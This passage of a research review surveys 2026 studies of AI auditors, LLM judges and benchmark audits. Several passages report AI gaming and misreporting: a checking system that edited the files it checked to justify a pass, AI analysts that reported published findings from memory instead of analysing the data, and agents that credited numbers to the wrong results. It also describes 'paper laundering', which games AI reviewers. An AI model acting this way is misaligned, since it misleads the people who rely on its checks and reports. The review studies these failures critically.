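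The system found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified, plus 51 that the experts had missed. In one AI-generated project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the code had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. The stated conclusion of another project was that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the mechanism it had identified retained −4.2% of the original performance. The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took less than 30 minutes on AI-generated projects and about an hour on human-written ones.

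The comparison somewhat favours the system, which evaluated each project three times and failed an item if any run failed it, while only one expert examined each project. The experts, who also co-wrote the study, rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. This suggests that most of the extra failures were real, but independent experts might have rated the assessments lower. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass.

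Versions of the tool that could not run the code, whether they read it or saw only the final report, agreed with the experts much less often and tended to fail too many projects. This supports Hullman's view that AI is well suited to basic integrity checks, and Bai and colleagues say that passing their checks does not guarantee high quality. But their checklist also covers statistical significance and whether findings generalise, which shows how easily one tool can combine both kinds of filter.

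Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write complete reviews, because a review system must preserve the diversity of reviewers' opinions and must not be trivially easy to game. They also tested what they call paper laundering, in which an LLM receives a paper's source text and its AI review and rewrites the paper. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher, although no new research had been done.

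Hullman calls this proposal a moratorium and rejects the standard behind it. She argues that any system that relies on proxies gives authors something to optimise, so waiting for one that nobody can game would mean waiting forever. She proposes that developers instead state what each signal measures and how it should affect a decision.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Baumann and colleagues ask for a system that authors can't *trivially* manipulate, which is a weaker demand than asking for one that nobody can game. They also say that meeting their two conditions would not be enough to justify full automation. The two sides still disagree mainly about what to do in the meantime, and much more about AI-written reviews than about narrow checks for fake references or broken code.

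### AI analysts that reach different conclusions

LLMs can also produce the analyses that these tools check. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave LLM-based analysts the red-card data, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and survey data on television news and political views. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate for each dataset, and the analysts made all other choices. Four LLMs worked under five sets of instructions, for a total of 4,946 runs.

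The instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to encouraging a search for analyses that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two extremes by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 points on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. Similarly, in earlier studies of human teams, analysts' prior beliefs were not strongly related to their results.

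A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 23% of the analyses done under neutral instructions, compared with 57% of those done under the strongest encouragement. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the differences between instructions but did not remove them, so some of the steered analyses looked methodologically sound to the auditor. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the analysts, and it rejected a smaller share of that model's analyses (18%) than of any other model's (26% to 48%). Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have been lenient toward work that resembled its own.

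In pilot runs, some AI analysts reported published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. An AI that did this in a replication check would inherit the original finding especially directly, because it would confirm the result by repeating it.

Results can also vary without any steering. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six LLMs to analyse records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They used two ways of prompting and four randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times. The estimated relationship between the number of appointments in a department and its rate of reappointment varied in size and sign, even when the randomness setting was zero. Most differences arose when the models prepared the data, for example in how they treated missing values.

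Like the human analyst's estimate, most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and estimates close to zero can easily have different signs. But a few runs could have led to a claim of a significant relationship, and if an author reported only one of those, the paper would not show that the other runs existed.

Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish the full range of results and the exact prompts. They also describe using AI analysts to test how much a team's undocumented choices matter. When they gave the analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card study, the new estimates clustered around the team's original one, which suggests that the undocumented choices mattered little. However, the AI analysts may share blind spots.

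### Literature tools and papers that are already famous

AI also influences which papers researchers read. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that in experiments by Algaba and colleagues, LLMs asked to generate reference lists favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues even more strongly than human authors do. This is evidence that LLMs amplify those human biases, but their lists showed less bias by gender, ethnicity and country than real reference lists did. A model that writes references from memory may also favour famous papers simply because its training text mentions them more often.

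Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* by supplying the papers. They gave each of eight LLMs 250 computer science questions, with ten candidate papers per question, and asked it to recommend one paper each time. They kept the titles and abstracts the same but swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between high-status and low-status papers. The recommendation changed in 2,328 of 5,940 comparisons (39%).

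Some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs, because the models used their default settings. In another condition, the researchers added impressive details to middling papers, and the recommendation changed in only 22% of cases. Chance should affect both conditions about equally, so it probably accounts for no more than 22 of the 39 percentage points.

A pilot experiment with three small models measured how much each detail mattered. Venue had the largest weight (0.35 of a total of 1), followed by two measures of the authors' citation records (0.29 and 0.19) and the paper's own citation count (0.14). The authors' institution had almost none (0.03). In the experiments on peer review, by contrast, the university's name alone affected scores. Models may give less weight to the institution when they have more specific information about status.

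Telling the models to ignore status reduced mentions of status in their explanations much more than it reduced the effect of status on their choices, so an auditor who read only the explanations would underestimate the bias. A mild version of the instruction even increased the number of changed recommendations in the three most advanced models. The experiment had no human baseline, so it can't show whether the LLMs rely on status more than people do.

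### Training a judge on citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive. They built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, from a set of 2.1 million, and trained LLMs to use the titles and abstracts to pick the more cited paper in each pair.

Their best model picked correctly in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 (81.6%). It did about as well on papers published after those in the training data. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed, so some of the improvement may come from greater consistency. The smallest model's rise from 5.3% to 61.9% must partly reflect greater consistency, because random guessing would score about 25%.

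The judge's input did not include the authors' names, and its accuracy also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same academic, so author fame can't explain all of what it learned. Accuracy also rose on pairs with closely matched topics, which suggests that topic popularity isn't the full explanation either.

The judge also predicted which of two ICLR submissions had received higher review scores with 88.5% accuracy, although it had never trained on reviews. Tong and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general sense of scientific quality. Reviewers and citing authors may instead respond to some of the same proxies in an abstract, such as a confident claim of novelty. Rewriting abstracts without changing the research they describe would help distinguish these explanations.

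Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. Three other LLMs compared its ideas with those of the same model before this training, and a majority of them preferred the new ideas 81.5% of the time. With a judge that had no citation training, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from training on an LLM's preferences and did not depend on citation data. No human experts rated the ideas and nobody carried them out, so it is unclear whether the model learned to propose better research or only to write proposals that LLMs prefer.

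## What AI auditors find and what they are built to look for

An AI auditor's findings are easier to check than a predicted citation count, because each one usually points to a file, a line of code or a number that a person can look up. But people can only check the defects the auditor reports. What it misses depends partly on what its builders told it to look for. The usual test compares its findings with defects that experts have already found, and reveals little about what the auditor misses.

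### How an auditor inspects a benchmark

Several recent auditors inspect benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers use to measure what AI systems can do. A task often has four parts: an instruction, a computing environment, a reference solution and a script that scores the answer. A capable system can fail because two parts contradict each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks. One instruction asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script checked for drug names.

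Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an auditor that works in stages:

1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and lists the parts of each task in a standard format.
2. An auditor agent, which can search files and run commands, inspects each task using a rubric that covers the instruction, the environment and the scoring.
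3. If records of earlier attempts by AI agents exist, the auditor can read those too. They may reveal faults that appear only when the code runs.
4. For each problem, the auditor records its type and severity, the files that contain the evidence, an explanation and a suggested fix.

BenchGuard, built by Tu and colleagues, is simpler. It puts all the parts of a task into a single request to an LLM, which checks them in turn, merges duplicate findings and gives each finding a confidence score. BenchGuard then drops findings that score below 0.3. To measure its performance, the researchers used a separate LLM to match the findings to a list of known defects.

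Both tools mainly check for missing information and for parts of a task that disagree. Agreement among the parts is a proxy for a good task. If the instruction, the solution and the scoring script share a scientific mistake, comparing them won't expose it, and the auditor has to know enough science to notice. Both tools also check one task at a time, so neither tests whether a benchmark as a whole measures the ability it is meant to measure.

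### Recovering what experts found

Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had already reviewed the tasks and revised 17 of them, and the researchers split those revisions into 24 issues. Five LLMs together identified 20 of the 24, for less than $15 in total. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13, and at least three of the five models agreed on only 11. An LLM matched BenchGuard's findings to the issues, and the total was 19 or 17 when two other models did the matching. The auditor built by Wang and colleagues found 15 issues with Opus 4.6.

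These figures are recall rates, the share of listed defects that the auditor finds, and they can mislead if the list is incomplete. Suppose a benchmark has 60 defects and experts have listed 24. Auditor A finds 20 of the listed defects and nothing else, while auditor B finds 12 of them and 30 unlisted ones.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' list found | 83% | 50% |
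| Share of all defects found | 33% | 70% |
| Share of findings that match the list | 100% | 29% |

Auditor B is much better but scores worse on both measures that use the list. High recall shows that an auditor finds what experts already look for, so an auditor that inherited the experts' blind spots could score as well as one that found everything.

The BixBench test may also favour BenchGuard. Of the 24 expert issues, 21 concerned missing or ambiguous information in the instruction. BenchGuard prompts its LLM to assume that most benchmark defects come from such instructions and to choose that category when in doubt. Tu and colleagues refined their categories while auditing BixBench and ScienceAgentBench, the benchmarks on which they tested BenchGuard. Several of them work at Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, although according to the paper the experts made the revisions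 independently of the tool.

The list for ScienceAgentBench is even less independent. It consists of 12 defects that the researchers found through their own auditing and the benchmark's creators then confirmed. The confirmation is good evidence that the defects are real and that several rounds of human review had missed them. But because the list came from auditing, an auditor's recall on it can't show how many defects remain.

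### Findings that match nothing on the list

The five models produced 383 findings on BixBench, counting duplicates, and 272 did not match any issue the experts had identified. Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 by hand in less than an hour. Most were complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm, objections to defensible scientific choices, requests for information the system already supplied, or minor clarifications. Only 24 described a clear contradiction that could change an answer. Several models had reported the same contradictions, so the 24 covered five distinct problems. In one, the scoring script removed a minus sign. In another, the question was about jackdaws but the expected answer seemed to describe a zebra finch.

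All five models also found that one reference solution dropped two samples, a step the instruction didn't mention. The experts had not listed this, perhaps because they considered the removal scientifically justified. The finding therefore doesn't match their list, even though anyone who followed the instruction literally would analyse different data from the reference solution. The experts' list can also contain doubtful entries. For one question, they had added a required number format even though the scoring already accepted either format.

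The overlap between the experts' and the auditor's findings allows a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. If the models are as likely to find a defect that experts missed as one that experts listed, their five new discoveries are about 83% of the defects experts missed, and only one more would remain. The true number remaining is probably higher. The issue that every model missed was an ambiguous "frequency ratio", and the issues they only partly matched involved conventions of the field. Experts might miss such defects too, because the conventions seem obvious to them. Tu and colleagues call the five discoveries possible inconsistencies because the benchmark's creators have not confirmed them.

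Someone therefore needs to examine the evidence for unmatched findings, preferably someone with the knowledge and authority to correct the task. Wang and colleagues could compare their auditor's findings with corrections that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, had proposed without seeing the audit. The auditor found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers set out to fix, or 17 if partial matches count. It also flagged 11 tasks outside the maintainers' list. The researchers checked 11 findings from seven of those tasks and fully confirmed eight of the findings.

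They checked other samples by hand as well:

| Findings checked | Number | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, from 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, from the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, from SWE-bench Verified, using records of agents' attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The study's main result is that the auditor reported a major defect in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks. If only 73% of those tasks really had one, the share would be about 19%. That estimate may be too low, because a task with several reported defects is more likely to have at least one real defect. But the hand-checked findings came from only 12 benchmarks, and the auditor could be less accurate on the other 156.

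The rate of major defects ranged from 13.2% for mathematics to 42.2% for safety and alignment. Safety benchmarks may actually be worse, since their scoring often relies on rubrics and LLM judges. The audit's own rubric may also suit them less well. Under that rubric, an instruction is defective if a reader can't tell from it what counts as a pass, which is a reasonable standard for an arithmetic problem but harder to meet when a question calls for judgement.

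### SWE-bench and the proxy of passing tests

SWE-bench gives an AI system a reported problem from a real software project, asks it to change the code, and then runs tests that the project's programmers wrote. Programmers also treat passing tests as a sign that a change works, so the benchmark uses a human proxy directly, without any machine having to learn it from marks. But the benchmark relies on the tests alone, while a programmer reviewing a change can also read it and accept a good solution that the tests did not anticipate.

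In 2024, OpenAI had people recheck the SWE-bench tasks and published a filtered set, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it announced that it had stopped evaluating its models on that set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

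That figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, which were 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose them because models struggled with them, and faulty tests can cause such struggles. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed. This is still enough to distort a comparison between strong systems, because once they solve most of the sound problems, their remaining failures come increasingly from the flawed ones.

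OpenAI gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading, and Wang and colleagues' auditor had flagged both as major problems. It did so without searching the web or looking at the projects' original fixes, though the underlying model might have learned about these widely used tasks during training. Two tasks are too few to show how often the auditor would agree with OpenAI's reviewers, but they do show that it doesn't always treat human-written tests as correct.

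Tests can also be too lenient. Wang and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues, who found that 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests. A faulty program can pass such tests, so correcting only overly strict tests would leave scores too high.

When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This would happen if the removed tasks had rejected correct work, but also if the auditor simply tended to flag tasks that agents had failed, because removing failures raises the average. The researchers offer a statistical test as evidence against the second explanation.

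Repairing tasks provides clearer evidence than removing them. After ScienceAgentBench corrected problems that BenchGuard had flagged, one small model's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while a score for another version of that model fell from 43.1% to 41.2%. The original benchmark had therefore sometimes given too much credit as well as too little.

### Misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents

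AI agents can now run experiments and write papers about them, and an auditor can compare each paper with the files the agent left behind. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, had examined each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed its integrity checks.

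The judge's 540 reports suggest that the agents rarely invented their results. The judge found hard-coded results in only 1% of the checks for them. But at least one part of a paper's description did not match the code in 52% of the relevant checks, and reported numbers did not match the records in 38%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and excluded settings and extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six had no source in the files. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another credited its new method with the baseline's score. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. The six without a source weren't necessarily invented, because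 an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

This makes one obvious automated check nearly useless. A program that only asks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers built a stricter checker, which compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to the matching value in the files. Its score is

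shared words / √(all distinct words in both × words in the paper's context)

The checker certifies a number only if its best match scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than nearby false values. For 0.4583, for example, it also tries values such as 0.4573 and 0.4593. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

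The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those came from the right source. It failed to certify about half of the correctly sourced numbers, so a failure to certify is weak evidence of an error. An LLM given the same evidence as the human annotators accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. The LLM seems more likely to accept a number because it looks plausible in context.

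The labels have limits. Both annotators belonged to the research team, and one revised four labels after an AI-assisted check against the written rules. In all four cases, the other annotator had already independently chosen the revised label.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubric to test whether the integrity verdicts depended on the judge. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The table shows the average share of integrity checks that papers failed, grouped by who developed the agent's model. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download.

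| Developer of the agent's model | Papers | Failed according to GPT-6 Astra | Failed according to Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The order of the three groups stayed the same. Anthropic's model also rated OpenAI's agents best, which is some evidence that they didn't do well only because an OpenAI model judged them. With Claude as the judge, the failure rate fell by the most percentage points for Anthropic's agents, but this difference between groups was not statistically significant. The rate fell by the largest proportion for OpenAI's agents. The judges also ran in different software, so the researchers can't attribute Claude's extra leniency to the models alone.

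Each judge was highly consistent with itself, so running the same judge again would not have revealed the disagreement between judges. Nobody resolved the disputed checks by hand, so it is unclear whether six or 12 papers deserved to pass.

An AI judge's ratings also depend on what it checks. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the Claude Opus 5.5 agent's papers almost as highly as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the automated checker certified only 14% of the Claude agent's numbers and 63% of Sol's. The judge made an average of 2.4 number checks per paper, while the Claude agent's papers each contained about 150 checkable numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the Claude agent's headline results were accurate but many of its other numbers were not traceable. If they are right, a few prominent results were a poor proxy for the whole paper.

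### Auditing how a model behaves

When auditors examine a chatbot's behaviour, they may have no correct answer to compare it with. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) instead compares a model with other models to detect restrictions that serve a provider's own interests, such as a refusal to discuss certain political topics.

Their auditor asks several models the same questions. LLM judges then rate each answer on a scale from factual objectivity to explicit censorship. For each question, the tool calculates

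d = target model's rating − median rating of the other models

and takes the median of d over all the questions. A statistical test then estimates whether the target differs from the other models by more than chance would explain.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum shaped the result by writing the rating scale and choosing cases that journalists had already reported, including DeepSeek-R1's answers about China. GPT-4o generated the questions, including 100 for the DeepSeek case. An audit like this can confirm or refute a public suspicion, but it is less likely to find a restriction that nobody had thought to ask about.

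The researchers check the LLM judges against a second method, which converts the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measures the distances between them. If both methods single out the same model, its answers probably do differ from the others, but human readers might not call the difference censorship. The comparison also can't detect a restriction that all the models share, because the target's rating would then equal the median. Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept this limit because they are looking only for behaviour peculiar to one provider.

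Human involvement doesn't automatically provide an independent check. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents, in either order. One agent suggested attacks, another (the Detector) identified possible failures, and a third drafted reports. The Detector sorted failures into eight types that the researchers had based on earlier literature.

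With this help, the students' average rate of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. They also tried a wider range of attack strategies, though some said the suggestions had limited their own ideas. The students decided what counted as a success, so part of the increase could come from the Detector influencing their judgement.

The Detector reported a failure in 275 of 310 turns of conversation, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those cases. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. This agreement can't show that the Detector was right, because the students saw its verdict before giving their own. They counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, and some complained that the Detector reported too many problems. A company that kept only the final reports might mistake them for independent human assessments.

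### Practitioners' demands on audit agents

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce and showed them the students' results. The practitioners wanted to evaluate the auditing agents as well as the shopping assistant. One described the change in the profession by saying, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." (Red teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.)

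They asked when the list of attack strategies was last updated and whether it included current techniques. One worried that AI-generated attacks would "converge upon averages" and miss unusual failures. Some warned that an auditing model could have the same blind spots as the model it examines. That was a realistic concern because the auditing agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5.

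The practitioners disagreed about which failures mattered most. One looked first at the most common type, another at the most severe, and a third at privacy, fairness and policy violations, which her team would escalate even when they were rare. A single overall score from an audit agent would hide these differences.

They also wanted to repeat a successful attack after developers had tried to fix the problem. The results are comparable only if the auditor stays the same or its users know what changed. Otherwise, a drop in reported failures could mean the assistant improved, or only that somebody altered the Detector. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording the version of each auditing agent and its prompts, and evaluating the agents regularly along with the system they audit.

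## How to test an AI grader when the human marks are in doubt

Developers usually test an LLM judge by having people re-mark a sample of the work and reporting how often their verdicts match the judge's. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of data-analysis tasks. Three people re-marked 450 answers between them without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 419 (93%). *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 96% agreement on 272 verdicts from LLM judges that evaluated the tool choices and citations of Brain Researcher, an AI system that helps neuroscientists analyse brain scans.

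### What re-marking a sample can show

The LongDS annotators received the same instructions as the judge. Unless a task allowed a margin of error, both had to fail any answer with a number that differed from the reference answer, so 0.12 was wrong if the reference was 0.125. High agreement shows that the judge followed this rule, but not that the rule measures skill at data analysis, because an annotator who considered 0.12 close enough still had to fail it. The audit did show that the judge was slightly lenient, since it passed 22 answers that people failed and failed nine that people passed.

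The Brain Researcher audit is weaker evidence because the checker compared each item with the recorded verdict, apparently without first marking it blind, and people may go along with a verdict they have already seen. Two of the three LLM judges also agreed on only about 80% of the citations, so a person who marked every citation would have to disagree with at least one of those two judges on 10% or more.

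A single agreement figure can also hide differences between kinds of item. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people used the LLM judges' rubric to mark about 1,000 chatbot replies to requests that tested research integrity. Agreement was lowest on covertly worded requests, both among the people and between the people and the LLMs.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had experts and an LLM judge classify what chatbots did with a claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts, which suggests that the categories are hard for experts and the judge alike. But on the items where both experts agreed, the judge chose the same one of four categories only 44.9% of the time, and disagreement between experts can't explain those misses. The figure rose to 85.2% when the only question was whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim,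 so the judge was much more useful for that question.

The Alternative Annotator Test is a more formal check of whether an LLM could replace a member of a group of annotators. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM match the rest, with a margin in the LLM's favour. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied it to two judging tasks, each with three annotators and 50 items. On one task, the LLM succeeded against two of the three people, which was enough to pass. However, an LLM that shares the group's bias will match the group better, so the bias helps it pass. As the worked example on essay length showed, agreement can favour a biased grader over a perfect one.

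Sometimes developers can avoid the problem by using the judge less. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested whether AI systems write correct bibliography entries. On 521 difficult fields, a person and the LLM judge agreed about 80% of the time, and when they disagreed, the judge was usually harsher. For example, it treated a link to a paper's preprint as a link to the wrong work. But exact matching against the true entry could settle 94.1% of all fields without an LLM, and on those fields the tested systems ranked in the same order.

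### Pairs in which the proxy and the quality disagree

In an ordinary sample, better answers are often longer, so a grader that measures quality and one that measures length may give similar marks. Test designers can tell the two apart by building pairs in which the worse answer scores higher on the proxy. LLMBar, a test set for LLM judges, includes pairs that set a correct answer against a wrong but superficially attractive one. With a plain prompt, the five judges Soumik tested chose the correct answer in 67% to 84% of such pairs.

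These pairs reduce reliance on doubtful human marks, because people can more easily agree on which answer is better when the difference is large. A good test needs some pairs where the longer answer is better and some where it is worse. If the longer answer is always worse, a judge that always picks the shorter one will get a perfect score. Soumik's padded and shortened answers covered both cases.

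The main weakness is that somebody must already suspect the proxy. Chen and colleagues describe an error that their automated review missed. An AI agent was testing whether differences between patients and healthy people were larger between brain networks than within them. It counted every statistically significant result as support, including results in the opposite direction. After a person noticed this by reading the code, support fell from nearly all the analyses to 12 of 24.

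Chen and colleagues then added a check for the direction of an effect and tested the review on 60 prepared cases. It accepted none of the 16 invalid analyses. But the researchers assembled the cases after adding the check, and the cases shared an origin with the review policy. They therefore treat the result as an upper limit on performance, not an estimate of how often the review would fail in practice.

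### Human baselines, expert panels and later outcomes

To find out whether the human marks carry a proxy, researchers can run the same one-feature test on human markers. They give some markers the original work and others the altered version, so that nobody sees both, and compare the change in average mark with the AI grader's. If the markers respond to the feature, researchers can hide it before collecting reference marks, for example by removing names or formatting. They can't do this with length, since shortening an essay changes what it says.

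Such tests need more people than most studies recruit. In Soumik's markdown test, 60 human verdicts gave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 verdicts.

Slower marking can remove some careless mistakes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three annotators labelled 299 chatbot replies for inappropriate agreement with the user. They worked alone, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and then settled on their individual labels. All three reached a verdict on 297 replies, and they were unanimous on 91% of those. Discussion can bring out a detail that one person missed, but a confident annotator may also persuade the others of a mistake. The 91% therefore doesn't measure agreement between independent annotators. Publishing the labels from before the discussion would show how much the discussion changed the level of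 agreement.

Experts can notice things that other markers would miss, but the marking scheme has to let them record what they see. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) recruited two annotators from a university counselling programme to code 60 replies offering emotional support. The annotators did not see the LLM judges' ratings, but they used the same framework, so they could not record anything important it left out. Asking them for an overall opinion before showing them the framework would have tested the framework too.

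Later outcomes don't reflect the markers' habits, but they do reflect other influences, as the medical experiments on cost and pain showed. They can also take years to appear and are often missing for rejected work. A university learns how well its admitted students do but not how well the rejected applicants would have done, so it can't easily tell whether its grader rejected good ones.

### Consistency tests without human marks

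Feng and colleagues test a judge without reference marks by checking whether it contradicts itself. They took 650 questions, generated six answers to each, and had the judge compare every pair of answers in both orders. Their local measure is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes with the order. Their global measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. For example, no ranking fits the verdicts of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

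Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases when one model had written all six answers, which made them similar in quality. Human annotators did worse, with up to 33% of pairs inconsistent on complex tasks. Having LLM judges write their own rubric for each question reduced the local measure of inconsistency by 16.1%.

Across 13 LLMs, both consistency measures correlated strongly (0.79 to 0.89) with performance on tests that have reference marks. This supports using consistency to compare general-purpose models, since more capable models tend to do better on both kinds of test. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent, so developers who selected or trained judges for consistency could end up with one that reliably applied a proxy.

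Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar checks on the people who supply reference marks. Repeating an item in a later session can reveal annotators with no settled opinion, and rewording it can reveal opinions formed on the spot. Changing the order can catch people who choose an answer without much thought. An annotator who consistently misreads the criterion would still pass these checks.

### Searching for unknown biases

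The methods described so far find only biases that somebody thought to test, or contradictions in the judge's own verdicts. *BiasScope* automates the search for others. It starts with seven known biases and repeats this procedure up to four times:

1. A "teacher" LLM rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it appeals to a known bias, while trying to keep the answer's outcome the same.
2. The judge under test compares the pairs and explains its choices.
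3. When the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning further. The teacher reads the explanation and names the bias that might be responsible.
4. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a second dataset to appeal to the new bias. If the judge makes more mistakes than before, the bias joins the list.

The second dataset, JudgeBench, covers mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge, and its labels record objective correctness instead of preference. The procedure found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, including preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat a source's exact wording.

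The number of biases on such a list is hard to interpret. As described, the procedure confirms a bias if errors increase at all, so a rewrite with no real effect could pass by chance. The average rise in error rates, 6.9 percentage points, is probably an overestimate because it covers only the biases that passed the test. The search also relies on judges' explanations, which often omit what influenced a verdict. No people judged the rewritten answers, so the results don't show which biases humans share.

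The method needs a dataset with objectively correct answers, so it would be hardest to use for essays and peer review, where human marks are most in doubt. A bias found on mathematics problems can still suggest a one-feature test for essays.

### Panels of models and their shared errors

Another common remedy is to let several LLMs vote, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works less well if they tend to err on the same items. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula says they provide as much information as

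k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

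On the first dataset, the panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, and they were wrong on 29 of those.

Newer models are more accurate but can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set with a preferred answer in each pair.

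| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Small open models and six frontier models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. Mixing strong and weak models did much more to make them independent, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate on these pairs than the three strong models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

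Wrong reference labels could also produce such correlations, because every judge that gives the right answer on a mislabelled item appears to make the same error. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 3% of items. The judges would appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59, which is very close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for their main panel of small models, but those models make so many errors that wrong labels matter less. Experts would need to recheck the pairs on which all three strong models were marked wrong to find out how many of the errors are real.

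The same problem affects comparisons with people. Kohli's estimates for human annotators were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the correct label was the one most annotators chose, so a mistake that most of them made didn't count as an error.

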